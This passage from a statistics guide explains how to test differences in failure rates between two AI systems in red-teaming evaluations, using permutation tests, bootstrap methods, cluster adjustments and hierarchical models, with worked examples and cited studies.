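Suppose that every attempt would have had the same outcome on either system. Let M be the number of possible shuffles, including the real assignment, and let T_j be the test statistic under shuffle j. If all M assignments were equally likely, the observed statistic is a random draw from T_1, …, T_M. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a statistic at least as large:

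p = (number of shuffles with T_j ≥ T_observed) / M

A p-value of 0.05 or less means that at most 0.05M values, including the observed one, are at least as large as the observed one. No more than 0.05M shuffles can meet that condition, because all those that do have values at least as large as the smallest value among them. The chance of drawing one of them is therefore at most 5 per cent. The argument requires only exchangeability, meaning that swapping the labels leaves the probability of the data unchanged, so it holds for any sample size, outcome distribution or choice of statistic.

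To adjust for a categorical covariate, the analyst shuffles labels within each stratum. The exact stratified test already did this for the running example, with a formula that avoids listing about 3 quadrillion shuffles. It gave a p-value of 0.25 by doubling the 12.6 per cent chance that B has at least 13 failures. Another common definition instead adds the 5.9 per cent chance of 8 or fewer failures, the results at least as far below the average of 10.8 as 13 is above it. This gives a two-sided p-value of 0.185. The Mantel-Haenszel test approximates the shuffle with a chi-square distribution, and Schnuerch and colleagues found that its false positive rate stayed close to 5 per cent even with 30 patients.

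When the shuffles are too numerous to list and no formula exists, a random sample of them is enough. With S random shuffles the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with T_j ≥ T_observed) / (S + 1)

The added 1 counts the real assignment and keeps the test valid for any S, because under the null hypothesis the real statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the S + 1. A thousand shuffles would put the p-value in the example within about 0.025 of 0.185. They would take seconds to compute and require no new runs of the systems.

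Shuffling all 60 labels without regard to attack type gives a p-value of 0.095, the same as Fisher's exact test. Ferkingstad, Holden and Sandve (2015), in *Monte Carlo Null Models for Genomic Data*, argue that null models which preserve more of the data's structure usually give larger p-values, and that a very low p-value can result from an inadequate null model. The stratified shuffle, which moves labels only within each attack type, preserves B's count of 12 of the 20 multi-turn attacks. Both shuffles are valid if the assignment was random. If red-teamers tended to give B the harder attack types, only the stratified shuffle can be valid, and only if their choices within each type were unrelated to difficulty.

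In a paired design, the analyst swaps the two systems' outcomes within each prompt. For yes/no outcomes this reproduces the exact McNemar test, but it also works for counts and graded scores. Significance at the 5 per cent level still requires at least six pairs, because five pairs have only 2⁵ = 32 possible swaps and so a p-value of at least 2/32, or 0.0625. With separate attempts, each system needs at least four, because three per system give only 20 shuffles and a minimum p-value of 0.10, while four give 70 and a minimum of 0.029.

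### Keeping each episode's count together

Permutation also handles violations that come in bursts, which made the exact test for Poisson counts invalid. The analyst shuffles whole episodes between the systems, so each episode's violations stay together. Suppose A and B each complete five episodes of equal length and commit 3 and 10 violations in total. The Poisson test gives a p-value of 0.092 however the violations are spread over the episodes, but the permutation p-value can change with how they are spread.

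| Violations per episode, A | Violations per episode, B | Poisson test | Shuffled episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 9 | 0.092 | 0.88 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.092 | 0.008 |

In the first row, nearly all of the difference comes from one episode, which was equally likely to be assigned to either system. In the second row, every episode on B was worse than every episode on A, and only 2 of the 252 possible shuffles separate the two groups this completely.

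If A's episodes ran longer than B's, their failure counts are not exchangeable even when the failure rates are equal. Failures per hour are not exchangeable either, because rates from short episodes are noisier. Fixing every episode at the same length in advance avoids this problem too. Otherwise the analyst has to adjust for episode length.

### Equal on average but not identical

The permutation test's null hypothesis is that the labels make no difference at all. Two systems can have the same average failure rate and still violate it, for instance if one fails a little in most episodes and the other rarely but badly. Whether the test then declares too many differences depends on the numbers of episodes. With n_A and n_B episodes, and variances σ²_A and σ²_B of the counts per episode, the difference in averages has variance

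σ²_A / n_A + σ²_B / n_B

Shuffling mixes the two sets of episodes, and in large samples the shuffled difference has variance

σ²_A / n_B + σ²_B / n_A

Shuffling the system labels gives the difference in average scores a variance of about σ_A²/n_B + σ_B²/n_A, whereas its true variance is σ_A²/n_A + σ_B²/n_B. The two are equal when n_A = n_B, so running equal numbers of episodes keeps the false positive rate close to its nominal level. Suppose instead that A has 45 episodes with a variance of 1 and B has 15 with a variance of 9. The true variance is 0.62 but the shuffled variance is 0.27, so when the true averages are equal, a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level finds a difference about 20 per cent of the time.

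A stratified shuffle has the same weakness. In the earlier example where system B was much worse on one attack type and much better on another, the Mantel-Haenszel test indicated a difference in the average 9 per cent of the time. The shuffle, which this test approximates, would do the same.

The usual remedy is to studentise the statistic, which means dividing the difference by a standard error that allows each system its own variance and is recomputed in every shuffle. The observed ratio and the shuffled ratios then both approach a standard normal distribution as the sample grows. Konietschke (2019) uses permutation methods of this kind, which are exact when the data are exchangeable and remain correct in large samples when they are not.

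It does not provide an exact test of the weaker hypothesis in a small sample. Pigorsch and colleagues studied counts whose dispersion differs between groups, and they write that no test yet controls false positives for every distribution that counts can follow.

### Permuting an adjusted score

With many covariates, stratified shuffling leaves too few attempts in each stratum to shuffle, while regression inflates false positives in small samples. Scheidegger and colleagues found that, with many covariates, this inflation largely disappeared only at 1,500 patients, and they suggest permutation for smaller trials.

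A permuted score test combines the two approaches, using regression to compute the statistic and shuffling to judge it. Barry, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *The permuted score test for robust differential expression analysis*, developed one for negative binomial counts. Ai and Niu (2026), in *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation*, extended it to other regression models and made it more robust. Their version works as follows, with X = 1 for attempts on B and X = 0 for attempts on A:

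1. Regress the outcomes on the covariates, leaving out the system label, and keep each attempt's residual ε.
2. Regress X on the covariates and keep each attempt's residual ν, which measures how surprising its assignment was.
3. Multiply the two, R = ν · ε, and compute the studentised score T = ΣR / √( ΣR² − (ΣR)² / n ).
4. Shuffle X over all n attempts, without regard to strata, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
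5. Compare the real T with the shuffled ones.

Step 1 runs only once, because shuffling the labels changes neither the outcomes nor the covariates. Step 2 must be rerun for each shuffle, because each shuffle produces a different chance imbalance in the covariates. For logistic regression, ε is the outcome minus the predicted probability. For the negative binomial, ε is the outcome minus the expected count, divided by 1 + kμ, which stops episodes with large expected counts from dominating. The second regression weights each attempt, using weights from the first regression.

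In the running example, the first regression predicts failure rates of 0, 30 and 65 per cent for the three attack types. The products add up to 2.2, the same surplus of failures on B as in the Mantel-Haenszel test, and T is 2.2/1.46, or 1.51. One possible shuffle gives B 9 role plays with 3 failures and 10 multi-turn attacks with 7 failures. Its surplus is 0.8 and T is 0.54, so it counts as less extreme than the observed result. The direct requests contribute nothing in any shuffle, so their separation is not a problem for the test.

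The exact guarantee can fail if the analyst estimates the dispersion parameter k from a model that includes the system label, because the estimate then contains information about the real assignment that the shuffles lack. Ai and Niu advise estimating k without the label, or re-estimating it and redoing the first regression in every shuffle.

#### Two routes to validity

If evaluators assigned attempts at random, the label is independent of the covariates and, under the null hypothesis, of the outcomes. Every shuffle was then as likely as the real assignment, so the proof above applies in full. Even a badly wrong regression, with missing covariates or the wrong distribution, can only reduce the test's power and cannot raise the false positive rate above 5 per cent.

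If red-teamers chose their targets, the label depends on the covariates, and free shuffling produces assignments that would hardly ever have happened, so the test loses its exact guarantee. It can still work in large samples, because the studentised score approaches a standard normal distribution for both the real and the shuffled labels. For this to hold, the regression must correctly model the average outcome at each covariate value. It does so automatically with one coefficient per attack type, but with a numerical difficulty score the analyst has to assume the shape of the curve. The covariates must also include everything that influenced both the choice of target and the outcome.

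This compromise is hard to avoid. Ai and Niu cite a 2020 proof by Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters that, when covariates are continuous, a test has no useful power if it controls false positives at every sample size and for any relation between label, outcome and covariates. This limit does not apply to shuffling within the strata of a categorical covariate.

The exact guarantee holds again if the evaluators know the probability that each attempt would go to B. They can then redraw the labels with those probabilities instead of shuffling them, a method called the conditional randomisation test. For example, evaluators could use it if they had designed the evaluation to send B two thirds of the multi-turn attacks and one third of the rest. Estimating the probabilities from the same data is riskier. One version of the test that did so had false positive rates of 11 to 13 per cent in three of Ai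 and Niu's simulated settings.

*Robust Distribution-Free Tests for the Linear Model* (Hilbert, MacEachern and Zhang, 2025) presents a covariate-adjusted permutation test that controls its error rate in finite samples even when the noise is skewed or heavy-tailed. The test is designed for linear models, which suit graded scores better than rare yes/no failures. Freedman and Lane's older procedure shuffles regression residuals and generally performs well, but Barry and colleagues point out that it has no finite-sample guarantee in any setting.

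Permutation can also allow for covariates selected from the data, as *Flexible covariate-adjusted exact tests of randomized treatment effects* (2014) found in simulations.

#### Why the standard error matters

The 2025 test divides the score by a standard error from the regression model's variance formula. Ai and Niu divide it by a standard error they estimate directly from the products R. Both tests are exact under random assignment, but they behave differently when the label depends on the covariates and the variance formula is wrong.

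They illustrate this with counts of two types. A quarter of the observations are of the first type and average 20, and the rest average 30. A Poisson regression gets these averages right. The variable under test varies three times as much, in standard deviations, within the first type as within the second. Their formulas imply these false positive rates for a two-sided 5 per cent test in a large sample:

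| Test | Variance 5 times the mean in both types | Variance 5 times the mean in the first type only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-based standard error, normal table | 38% | 31% |
| Model-based standard error, shuffled labels | 5% | 18% |
| Estimated standard error, shuffled labels | 5% | 5% |

Shuffling alone corrects a variance estimate that is wrong by the same factor everywhere, because the error rescales the real and shuffled scores equally. It fails in the last column because the real labels vary most where the counts are noisiest. Shuffling spreads that variation evenly, so the shuffled scores are too tightly bunched. Simulations with 500 observations matched the theory.

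An AI evaluation would be affected this badly only if the noisy type were split evenly between the systems while one system received 97 of every 100 attempts of the other type. Barry and colleagues likewise found that a wrong dispersion parameter hardly mattered in their example. But estimating the standard error from the data is no harder and seems the safer default.

#### How well it works in small samples

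Barry and colleagues shuffled each gene's values in real gene-expression data so that no gene truly differed between the groups. After the usual correction for testing many genes, two standard negative binomial programs still produced an average of 1,138 and 83 false positives, respectively. A permuted version of the second program produced none. In simulations with 100 observations, more than 35 per cent of the differences flagged by standard regression were false, against a target of 10 per cent. The permuted test met the target at every sample size from 100 to 1,000, including when the label depended on the covariates. With 1,000 observations, it had about the same power as standard regression.

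In one setting of Ai and Niu's simulations, only about 10 of the 400 observations carried the label under test, which resembles comparing ten expensive runs of a new system with several hundred runs of its predecessor. Their test, which shuffles labels, had a false positive rate of 5.3 per cent under random assignment. Two competing methods, which randomly reverse the signs of the products R, had rates of about 12 per cent. Reversing signs produces a symmetric null distribution, but the true distribution is skewed when one group is tiny. The rate for Ai and Niu's test also stayed close to 5 per cent when the label depended on the covariates.

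Using a normal table can also make a test too cautious. Ai and Niu tested rare mutations using real mutation data from 474 cancer cell lines and simulated outcomes. They used a related statistic that multiplies residuals from two machine-learning regressions. The false positive rate was 1.3 per cent with the normal table and 4.9 per cent with permutation. For a mutation present in only four cell lines, permutation raised the chance of detecting the largest simulated effect from 42 to 72 per cent.

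For a randomised evaluation of 60 attempts, the proof makes simulations of the false positive rate unnecessary. If red-teamers chose their targets, the guarantee is much weaker because it holds only for large samples, and the smallest such sample in Barry and colleagues' simulations had 100 observations. Ai and Niu also acknowledge that their theory does not explain why permutation improves accuracy in small samples. With a few dozen attempts and a categorical covariate, shuffling within strata is better supported.

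Refitting a machine-learning model in every shuffle can be slow, so Ai and Niu stop early when the outcome is clear. Their test ends once 15 shuffles have produced a statistic that matches or exceeds the real one. If the fifteenth occurs at shuffle 60, the p-value is 15/60, or 0.25. If none occurs in the first 285 shuffles, that is enough to declare a difference at the 5 per cent level. The exact guarantee still holds with early stopping.

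### Simulating from a model without a system effect

The parametric bootstrap generates new outcomes while keeping each attempt's covariates and system label fixed. The analyst fits a regression of the outcome on the covariates, without the system label, and uses its predictions to simulate an outcome for every attempt. Running the planned adjusted analysis on a few thousand simulated datasets gives the null distribution, and the analyst calculates the p-value with the same formula as for random shuffles.

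In the running example, every simulated role play has a 30 per cent chance of failing and every simulated multi-turn attack has a 65 per cent chance, whichever system receives it. The stratified difference between the systems is at least 15 points in either direction in 14 per cent of the simulated datasets, so p = 0.14.

Unlike shuffling, this method can handle unequal exposure, because the model can simulate 400 hours for one system and 250 for the other. It can also handle labels that depend on the covariates, because the labels stay fixed. However, it relies entirely on the model. When the variance of the counts is twice their mean, a Poisson bootstrap has the same false positive rate as the Poisson test, about 17 per cent. A negative binomial bootstrap depends on the estimated k. In the example, the model also assigns direct requests a zero probability of success, based on 20 attempts.

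Simulation does not automatically correct for overfitting either. In the earlier paired evaluation with one coefficient per prompt, simulating from the fitted model gives the same misleading p-value of 0.01 as the logistic regression. The model predicts a 50 per cent failure rate for both systems on every prompt where they disagreed, and either 0 or 100 per cent on the others, so the simulated differences have half the variance they should. Dividing each difference by its own standard error helps, because the standard errors in the simulated datasets shrink in the same way as the one in the real data.

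### Learning the null from many comparisons

The methods so far build a null distribution for a single comparison. Researchers who make thousands of comparisons at once, as in genomics, can estimate the null distribution from the test statistics themselves. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) distinguishes this empirical null from the theoretical null, such as a standard normal curve.

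Bradley Efron proposed the best-known version in 2004. The analyst converts every comparison to a z-value and assumes that those near the centre come mostly from comparisons with no real difference. Fitting a normal curve with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ to that central part gives a new reference distribution:

p = 2 · [ 1 − Φ( |z − μ₀| / σ₀ ) ]

If the central z-values have a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1, the standard errors are too small throughout. A z-value of 2.5 then has a p-value of 0.054, instead of 0.012 under the standard normal. The analyst can make this correction without knowing why the standard errors are too small, which could be due to overdispersion, overfitting or an omitted covariate.

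The method fits the middle of the distribution and extrapolates to the tails. *Empirical Null Estimation via Adaptive Shifting and Tail Reconstruction* (2026) warns that a good fit in the centre need not give accurate tail probabilities. The method also needs many comparisons. Even if all the comparisons were known to be null and independent, 20 z-values would determine σ₀ only to within about 16 per cent, and an estimate 16 per cent too low gives a false positive rate of 10 per cent. A thousand z-values would determine σ₀ to within about 2 per cent.

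Pooling can also produce p-values below the minimum that a small permutation test allows. *Detecting differentially expressed genes for syndromes* selects the genes with p-values of at least 0.1, shuffles their treatment labels, and combines the resulting statistics into one null distribution. With three samples per group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, but pooling across 10,000 genes gives 200,000 null statistics. Pooling is valid only if the genes have similar null distributions.

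Few AI evaluations meet these conditions. Comparing 30 models in pairs gives 435 z-values, but each model appears in 29 of them, so the values are far from independent. Many of the models also really differ. An automated suite that checks several hundred separate behaviours in a model and its near-identical successor is more promising. An evaluation with one overall comparison and three attack types has too few z-values to estimate a null distribution.

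### Running a system against itself

Evaluators can also create comparisons known to be null by randomly dividing one system's attempts into two groups and running the whole adjusted analysis on them. Any statistically significant difference is a false positive. The closest published parallel comes from cell biology. Tests of *barbieQ*, a software package for tracking families of cells, split similar samples at random into two groups, 100 times for each set of samples, with as few as three samples per group.

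Self-comparison checks the whole analysis, including how the software handles separation and any mistakes in the code. If 5 per cent of the self-comparisons have a ratio beyond ±2.3, the evaluators can use 2.3 instead of 1.96 as the threshold for the real comparison. Each self-comparison should have the same number of attempts and the same mix of attack types as the real one. With a hundred self-comparisons, an estimated false positive rate of 5 per cent has a standard error of 2.2 points, which is too large to distinguish 5 per cent from 8. A thousand independent self-comparisons would reduce the standard error to 0.7 points, but repeated splits of the same 60 attempts are not independent. An archive of several hundred attempts on an older system would be a better source of self-comparisons.

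The old system's noise may differ from the new one's. If only the new system fails in bursts, a threshold based on the old one will be too low. Running self-comparisons on both systems makes sense where the budget allows.

A less obvious problem arises when both halves of a self-comparison receive the same prompts. The two copies have identical failure probabilities on every prompt, so the only noise is the randomness of the responses. Two different systems can be equally safe on average and still have different weak spots, and which of them looks worse then depends on the prompts that the evaluators happened to choose. Suppose the difference in failure probability has a standard deviation of τ across prompts, and the outcomes on a single prompt have an average variance of s². With n prompts and r runs of each prompt per system, the variance of the overall difference is

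( τ² + 2s² / r ) / n

The self-comparison captures only the second term. With τ = 30 percentage points, s² = 0.15 and one run per prompt, that term accounts for 77 per cent of the variance, and the resulting false positive rate is about 9 per cent. With ten runs per prompt, it accounts for only 25 per cent, and the rate rises to 33 per cent. Repeating prompts makes the self-comparison look more precise but gives the evaluators no information about prompts they did not use. If their conclusion concerns only the prompts in the evaluation, the first term is irrelevant and the self-comparison is adequate.

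Giving each copy its own random sample of prompts adds differences in prompt difficulty to the null distribution, which is appropriate for a separate-attempts design. The distribution still cannot show how two different systems diverge on the same prompt.

### Shuffling clusters as a whole

Attempts that share a template, attacker or scenario tend to succeed or fail together, and a null distribution has to preserve this dependence. Suppose an evaluation uses six attack templates with ten attempts each, and assigns three templates to each system. If all ten attempts succeed for each of B's templates and none succeed for A's, then B fails 30 times in 30 and A never fails. Shuffling the 60 attempts individually gives a p-value below one in ten quadrillion. Shuffling whole templates, which is how the evaluators assigned them, gives p = 0.10, because there are only 20 ways to give three of the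 six templates to each system.

The other methods also have to preserve the clustering of attempts. A self-comparison has to place all the attempts from one template in the same half if the real comparison did so. A parametric bootstrap has to draw one random effect for each cluster and then simulate the attempts within it. *A Two-Part Mixed Model for Differential Expression Analysis* generates its null data this way, drawing one set of random effects per person and simulating 20 cells for each person.

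Running every template on both systems is a better design when possible. The analyst can then swap the two systems' complete results within each template. With six templates, this gives 2⁶ = 64 arrangements and a minimum p-value of 0.031. With only five, the minimum rises to 0.0625, no matter how many attempts each template has.

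## Hierarchical models and clustered attempts

Shuffling whole templates accounts for the dependence among attempts on the same template, but with six templates it can produce only a few distinct p-values. Hierarchical models extract more information from the same data by treating the templates as draws from a wider population and estimating how much templates in that population differ. Before using one, an evaluator has to decide whether the conclusion is about only the prompts in the evaluation or about the wider population.

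### These prompts or attacks of this kind

The fixed-set claim "B fails more often than A on these 30 prompts" and the population claim "B fails more often than A on attacks of this kind" have different standard errors. In NIST AI 800-3, a report from the US standards agency, Keller and colleagues call the corresponding quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. For a population claim, the variance of a difference over n prompts with r runs each is the full earlier formula, ( τ² + 2s² / r ) / n. For a fixed-set claim, τ², the variation in the systems' difference from prompt to prompt, drops out, leaving only the noise in the responses. The table gives the standard errors for 30 prompts, again with τ = 30 percentage points and s² = 0.15.

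| Runs per prompt | Standard error, these prompts (points) | Standard error, attacks of this kind (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.6 |

With ten runs per prompt, a 10-point difference has a p-value of 0.002 for the first claim and 0.11 for the second. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, notes the same pattern on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It adds that the usual formula, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

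A fixed-set claim suits a suite of known attacks that every new version must resist. Most other safety evaluations need the population claim, because real attackers will also use prompts that the evaluators didn't test. That claim requires the tested prompts to resemble a random sample from the population. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes this explicit by treating the harmful requests in a red-teaming exercise as draws from a distribution of attackers' goals. In practice, red-teamers write the prompts themselves or reuse ones that worked before, so the population is probably closer to "prompts this team would write", and a wider standard error doesn't extend the result beyond it.

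### Repeated generations are not new prompts

An analysis that pools 100 runs of one prompt counts them as 100 independent attempts, although they give no information about the next prompt.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates the sources of error. For N items, V wordings of the instructions and R repeats, and leaving out the terms for judges and temperature, the variance of an average score is

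σ²(item) / N + σ²(wording) / V + σ²(item × wording) / (N · V) + σ²(repeat) / (N · V · R)

More repeats reduce only the last term. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, differences between questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance. Asking every question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same number of calls for more questions and then for more wordings.

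Messing also analysed 141 responses from a safety benchmark, each judged by three language models. Terms involving the choice of judge made up 73 per cent of the variance. Using three judges and three wordings halved the standard error at 9 times the original cost, while a design with five wordings and eight repeats reduced it by a further 5 per cent at 120 times the original cost. Those figures apply to a single average score. When two systems are compared, a judge's strictness cancels out if it is the same for both, but errors in interpreting one system's style of refusal do not.

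Repeated tries can also change what a score measures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* calculates that if an attack counts as successful when any of 392 tries succeeds, a prompt with a 1 per cent chance per try has a 98 per cent chance of success. Such scores are comparable between two systems only if the number of tries is the same for both.

### Sixty attempts from six templates

The intra-cluster correlation ρ measures clustering as the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between templates. If evaluators assign whole templates to one system or the other, with m attempts from each, every attempt shares a covariance with its m − 1 siblings, and the variance of the comparison grows by the design effect:

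1 + (m − 1) · ρ

For 60 attempts from 6 templates with ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. The 60 attempts therefore carry as much information as about 21 independent ones (60/2.8). A test that treats them as independent estimates the variance at little more than a third of its true value, and its false positive rate is about 24 per cent.

| Templates × attempts per template | Design effect | Equivalent independent attempts |
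| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 × 1 | 1.0 | 60 |
| 20 × 3 | 1.4 | 43 |
| 12 × 5 | 1.8 | 33 |
| 6 × 10 | 2.8 | 21 |
| 6 × 100 | 20.8 | 29 |

Doubling the number of templates adds more information than running ten times as many attempts on the same six. However many attempts the evaluators run on a template, those attempts provide no more information than 1/ρ independent attempts, which is five here.

Running both systems on every template avoids most of this loss. If each template raises or lowers both failure rates by the same amount, the variance of the estimated difference falls to 1 − ρ of what it would be with independent attempts, so 60 attempts give the same precision as 75 independent ones. Templates that expose one system's particular weaknesses still add variance when the estimate is meant to apply to the whole population of templates.

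### Planning by the number of sources

The design effect is useful for planning only if evaluators can guess ρ in advance. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested whether they can estimate it from earlier results. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Pilot data on 15 source questions gave ρ = 0.74, so variants of one template were nearly interchangeable. A score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. Ordinary 95 per cent intervals do not account for this difference, and their coverage fell from 99 per cent with 100 templates to 51 per cent with 10.

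The textbook design effect predicted that, on held-out questions, concentrating the problems on 10 templates would multiply the standard deviation by 2.77. The measured ratio was 3.52. Most of the gap arose because the 100-template design used up a large share of the available templates, which made its scores unusually stable. With t templates drawn from a pool of T, the variance between templates enters as

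(1 − t/T) · σ²(between) / t

Including this correction raised the prediction to 3.49. The same factor connects the two kinds of claim, because the term vanishes when the evaluation uses every template of interest (t = T), while almost all of it remains when the population is very large and t/T is close to zero.

On SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 software repair tasks from 12 code repositories, ρ was only 0.037, but taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of drawing them at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Public results from ten earlier AI systems predicted the typical increase for 119 others to within 3 per cent, and results from three systems were nearly as accurate. Differences in task difficulty explained much of the clustering, since ρ fell to 0.012 after Qiu removed them. In a safety evaluation, adjusting for attack type could similarly remove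 part of the correlation within templates.

Evaluators who have logs from earlier models can therefore choose the number of templates before making any new model calls. A new pilot is harder to justify for a single evaluation. Qiu's pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 for the evaluation it was meant to plan.

Both benchmarks measure capability, and Qiu predicted the spread of one system's score rather than the spread of the difference between two systems' scores. The value of ρ for attack templates could lie anywhere between these results, though variants of one jailbreak seem more like variants of one mathematics problem than like tasks from one repository. At ρ = 0.74, 60 attempts from 6 templates would give only about as much information as 8 independent attempts. Multiplying the width of the ordinary intervals by the square root of the pilot design effect restored coverage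 to 93–98 per cent on the concentrated mathematics designs. This correction failed for the kind of score many jailbreak evaluations use, which counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. With 16 attempts per problem, coverage reached only 85 and 76 per cent on the two most concentrated designs.

### Cluster-robust errors with few clusters

Without earlier data, the analyst has to estimate the effect of clustering from the evaluation itself. Cluster-robust standard errors do this by adding up the residuals within each cluster before squaring them, so that attempts which err together count together. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, apply the idea to comparisons of two models on the same test data. For a difference in failure rates, with dᵢ the difference between the two outcomes on prompt i and N prompts in all, their variance reduces to

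Var(d̂) = (1/N²) · Σ [ sum of (dᵢ − d̂) within the cluster ]², summed over clusters

This allows any pattern of dependence within a cluster. But the guarantee holds only as the number of clusters grows, and the theory excludes failure rates of exactly 0 or 100 per cent.

The variance estimate is too small when there are few clusters, for the same reason that ordinary robust standard errors are. If each system receives three templates, the estimate from the summed residuals is a third too low on average and also very noisy. The false positive rates below, at a nominal 5 per cent, assume that template averages are roughly normal and equally variable.

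| Standard error | Reference table | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cluster-robust, uncorrected | normal | 18% |
| Variance multiplied by 6/5, a common software default | t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
| Bell-McCaffrey | t, 4 degrees of freedom | 5% |

Robert Bell and Daniel McCaffrey's 2002 correction enlarges each cluster's residuals according to the cluster's leverage. Each template here has a leverage of one third, so the correction multiplies its squared residual sum by 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5, which removes the bias. The correction also calculates the degrees of freedom from the design instead of counting clusters. Three templates per system give 4 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 2.78 standard errors. If A had four templates and B two, there would be only about 2 degrees of freedom and the threshold would exceed 4.

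Qiu points out that the repair still depends on the clusters in the sample. A system with a single template gives no information about how templates differ. The repair also fails in the earlier example, where all three of B's templates always succeeded and A's never did, because every residual is zero and so is the standard error. Resampling whole clusters with the bootstrap has similar problems. In Qiu's tests, its nominal 95 per cent intervals covered the true score 85 per cent of the time with 10 templates, 53 per cent with two repositories and never with one.

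### A logistic mixed model

A mixed model combines ordinary coefficients, here for the system and the attack type, with random effects that follow a distribution. For an attempt with prompt i, where S is 1 for system B and 0 for system A,

log[ p / (1 − p) ] = β₀ + β_S · S + β_type + uᵢ + wᵢ · S

uᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ_u²) and wᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ_w²)

The prompt effect uᵢ makes a prompt more or less effective against both systems, and the interaction wᵢ adds a further difference for B alone. The software estimates the standard deviations of uᵢ and wᵢ instead of a free coefficient for every prompt, which avoids the false positives that those coefficients caused in paired data. If attempts share a template or an attacker, the model needs another random effect for each kind of cluster.

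If the model leaves out wᵢ, extra runs of the same prompts shrink the standard error of β_S towards zero, so a population claim about the difference becomes close to a fixed-set claim. Estimating σ_w requires several runs of at least some prompts on each system. In a separate-attempts design with one run per prompt, even σ_u cannot be distinguished from ordinary randomness.

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) fitted models of this kind to four AI systems' responses to 363 adversarial scenarios, with random effects for prompts and raters. The prompt effects on attack success had a standard deviation of 1.74 in log odds. If a typical prompt works 10 per cent of the time, one a standard deviation stronger works 39 per cent of the time and one a standard deviation weaker works 2 per cent.

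The 52,272 ratings in that study are nine ratings each of 5,808 responses. Ford and colleagues describe no random effect for response or for prompt by system, so their intervals may be too narrow. GPT-5's odds of a higher harm rating were 1.30 times those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an interval from 1.20 to 1.40. If the nine raters of each response always agreed, the interval should be about three times as wide on the log scale, from 1.03 to 1.64, before allowing for the systems doing badly on different prompts. The raters agreed only part of the time, so the right width lies between the two. The same correction would hardly matter for Pixtral Large, whose odds were 9.6 times Claude's.

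Mixed models also make it easy to report the wrong rate. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), an earlier study of the same scenarios, reported an estimated 2.8 per cent chance of a successful attack on Claude Sonnet 3.5, although about 11 per cent of attacks succeeded. The lower figure is for a typical prompt and rater, with both random effects set to zero. The prompts varied greatly in strength, and the strong ones raise the average much more than the weak ones lower it. Averaging over the fitted spread of prompts and raters gives about 9 per cent, which accounts for most of the gap. For a headline difference, analysts should average a mixed model's predictions over the prompts, as in standardisation.

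### Partial pooling

When templates differ with an intra-cluster correlation of ρ, the best simple estimate of the failure rate for one with m attempts is a weighted average of its own rate and the overall rate, with a weight on its own rate of

m · ρ / [ 1 + (m − 1) · ρ ]

With ρ = 0.2 and the running example's overall failure rate of 32 per cent, a template with 8 failures in 10 attempts gets a weight of 0.71 and an estimate of 66 per cent. A template with 2 failures in 2 attempts gets a weight of 0.33, and its estimate falls from 100 to 55 per cent. The method is called partial pooling because it lies between ignoring the other templates and lumping all the attempts together. It suits estimates for particular attack types, where the raw rates are based on 8 to 12 attempts per system and the highest is probably inflated by chance.

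Pooling reduces noise but adds bias. It pulls the estimate for a truly exceptional attack type towards the estimates for the others, and the pull is strong when there are few attempts.

### Hierarchical models on AI benchmarks

Keller and colleagues tested logistic mixed models on simulated data and on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. When well specified, the mixed models gave much the same accuracy estimates as simple averaging, but with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, averaging several runs per question narrowed the intervals somewhat, and the mixed model narrowed them further. This extra precision comes from added assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of question difficulty. The gain may also be smaller when comparing two systems, because their results provide much less information about each question's difficulty than results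 from 22 models.

The models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies, but the variance split differently. On the table task, their answers to any one question were more consistent, and performance varied more between questions. New questions would therefore help more on the table task, and repeated runs more on the fallacy task. Question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for humans and for language models. A red-teamer's own rating of an attack could be an equally poor covariate, so evaluators would do better to measure difficulty on an older system.

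In *HiBayES*, AISI researchers Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a Bayesian framework and software that they describe as robust with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution for each unknown quantity and updates it with the data to give a posterior distribution. A 95 per cent credible interval contains 95 per cent of the posterior probability.

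Luettgau and colleagues ran four AI models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks, about ten times per task in each setting. On most tasks, an agent either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A beta-binomial model, which gives each set of repeated attempts its own success probability, predicted the data better than a binomial model that did not. When agents behave this way, ten runs of a task provide little more information than one.

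The evidence that hierarchical intervals reflect uncertainty more accurately is weaker. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that conventional error bars are too narrow, but they compare 95 per cent intervals from their model with bars showing one standard error, which are about half as wide by definition. With as much data as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 6,768 reasoning answers, pooling changes hardly anything, and their model and the ordinary formula both give a 95 per cent interval of 83 to 85 per cent.

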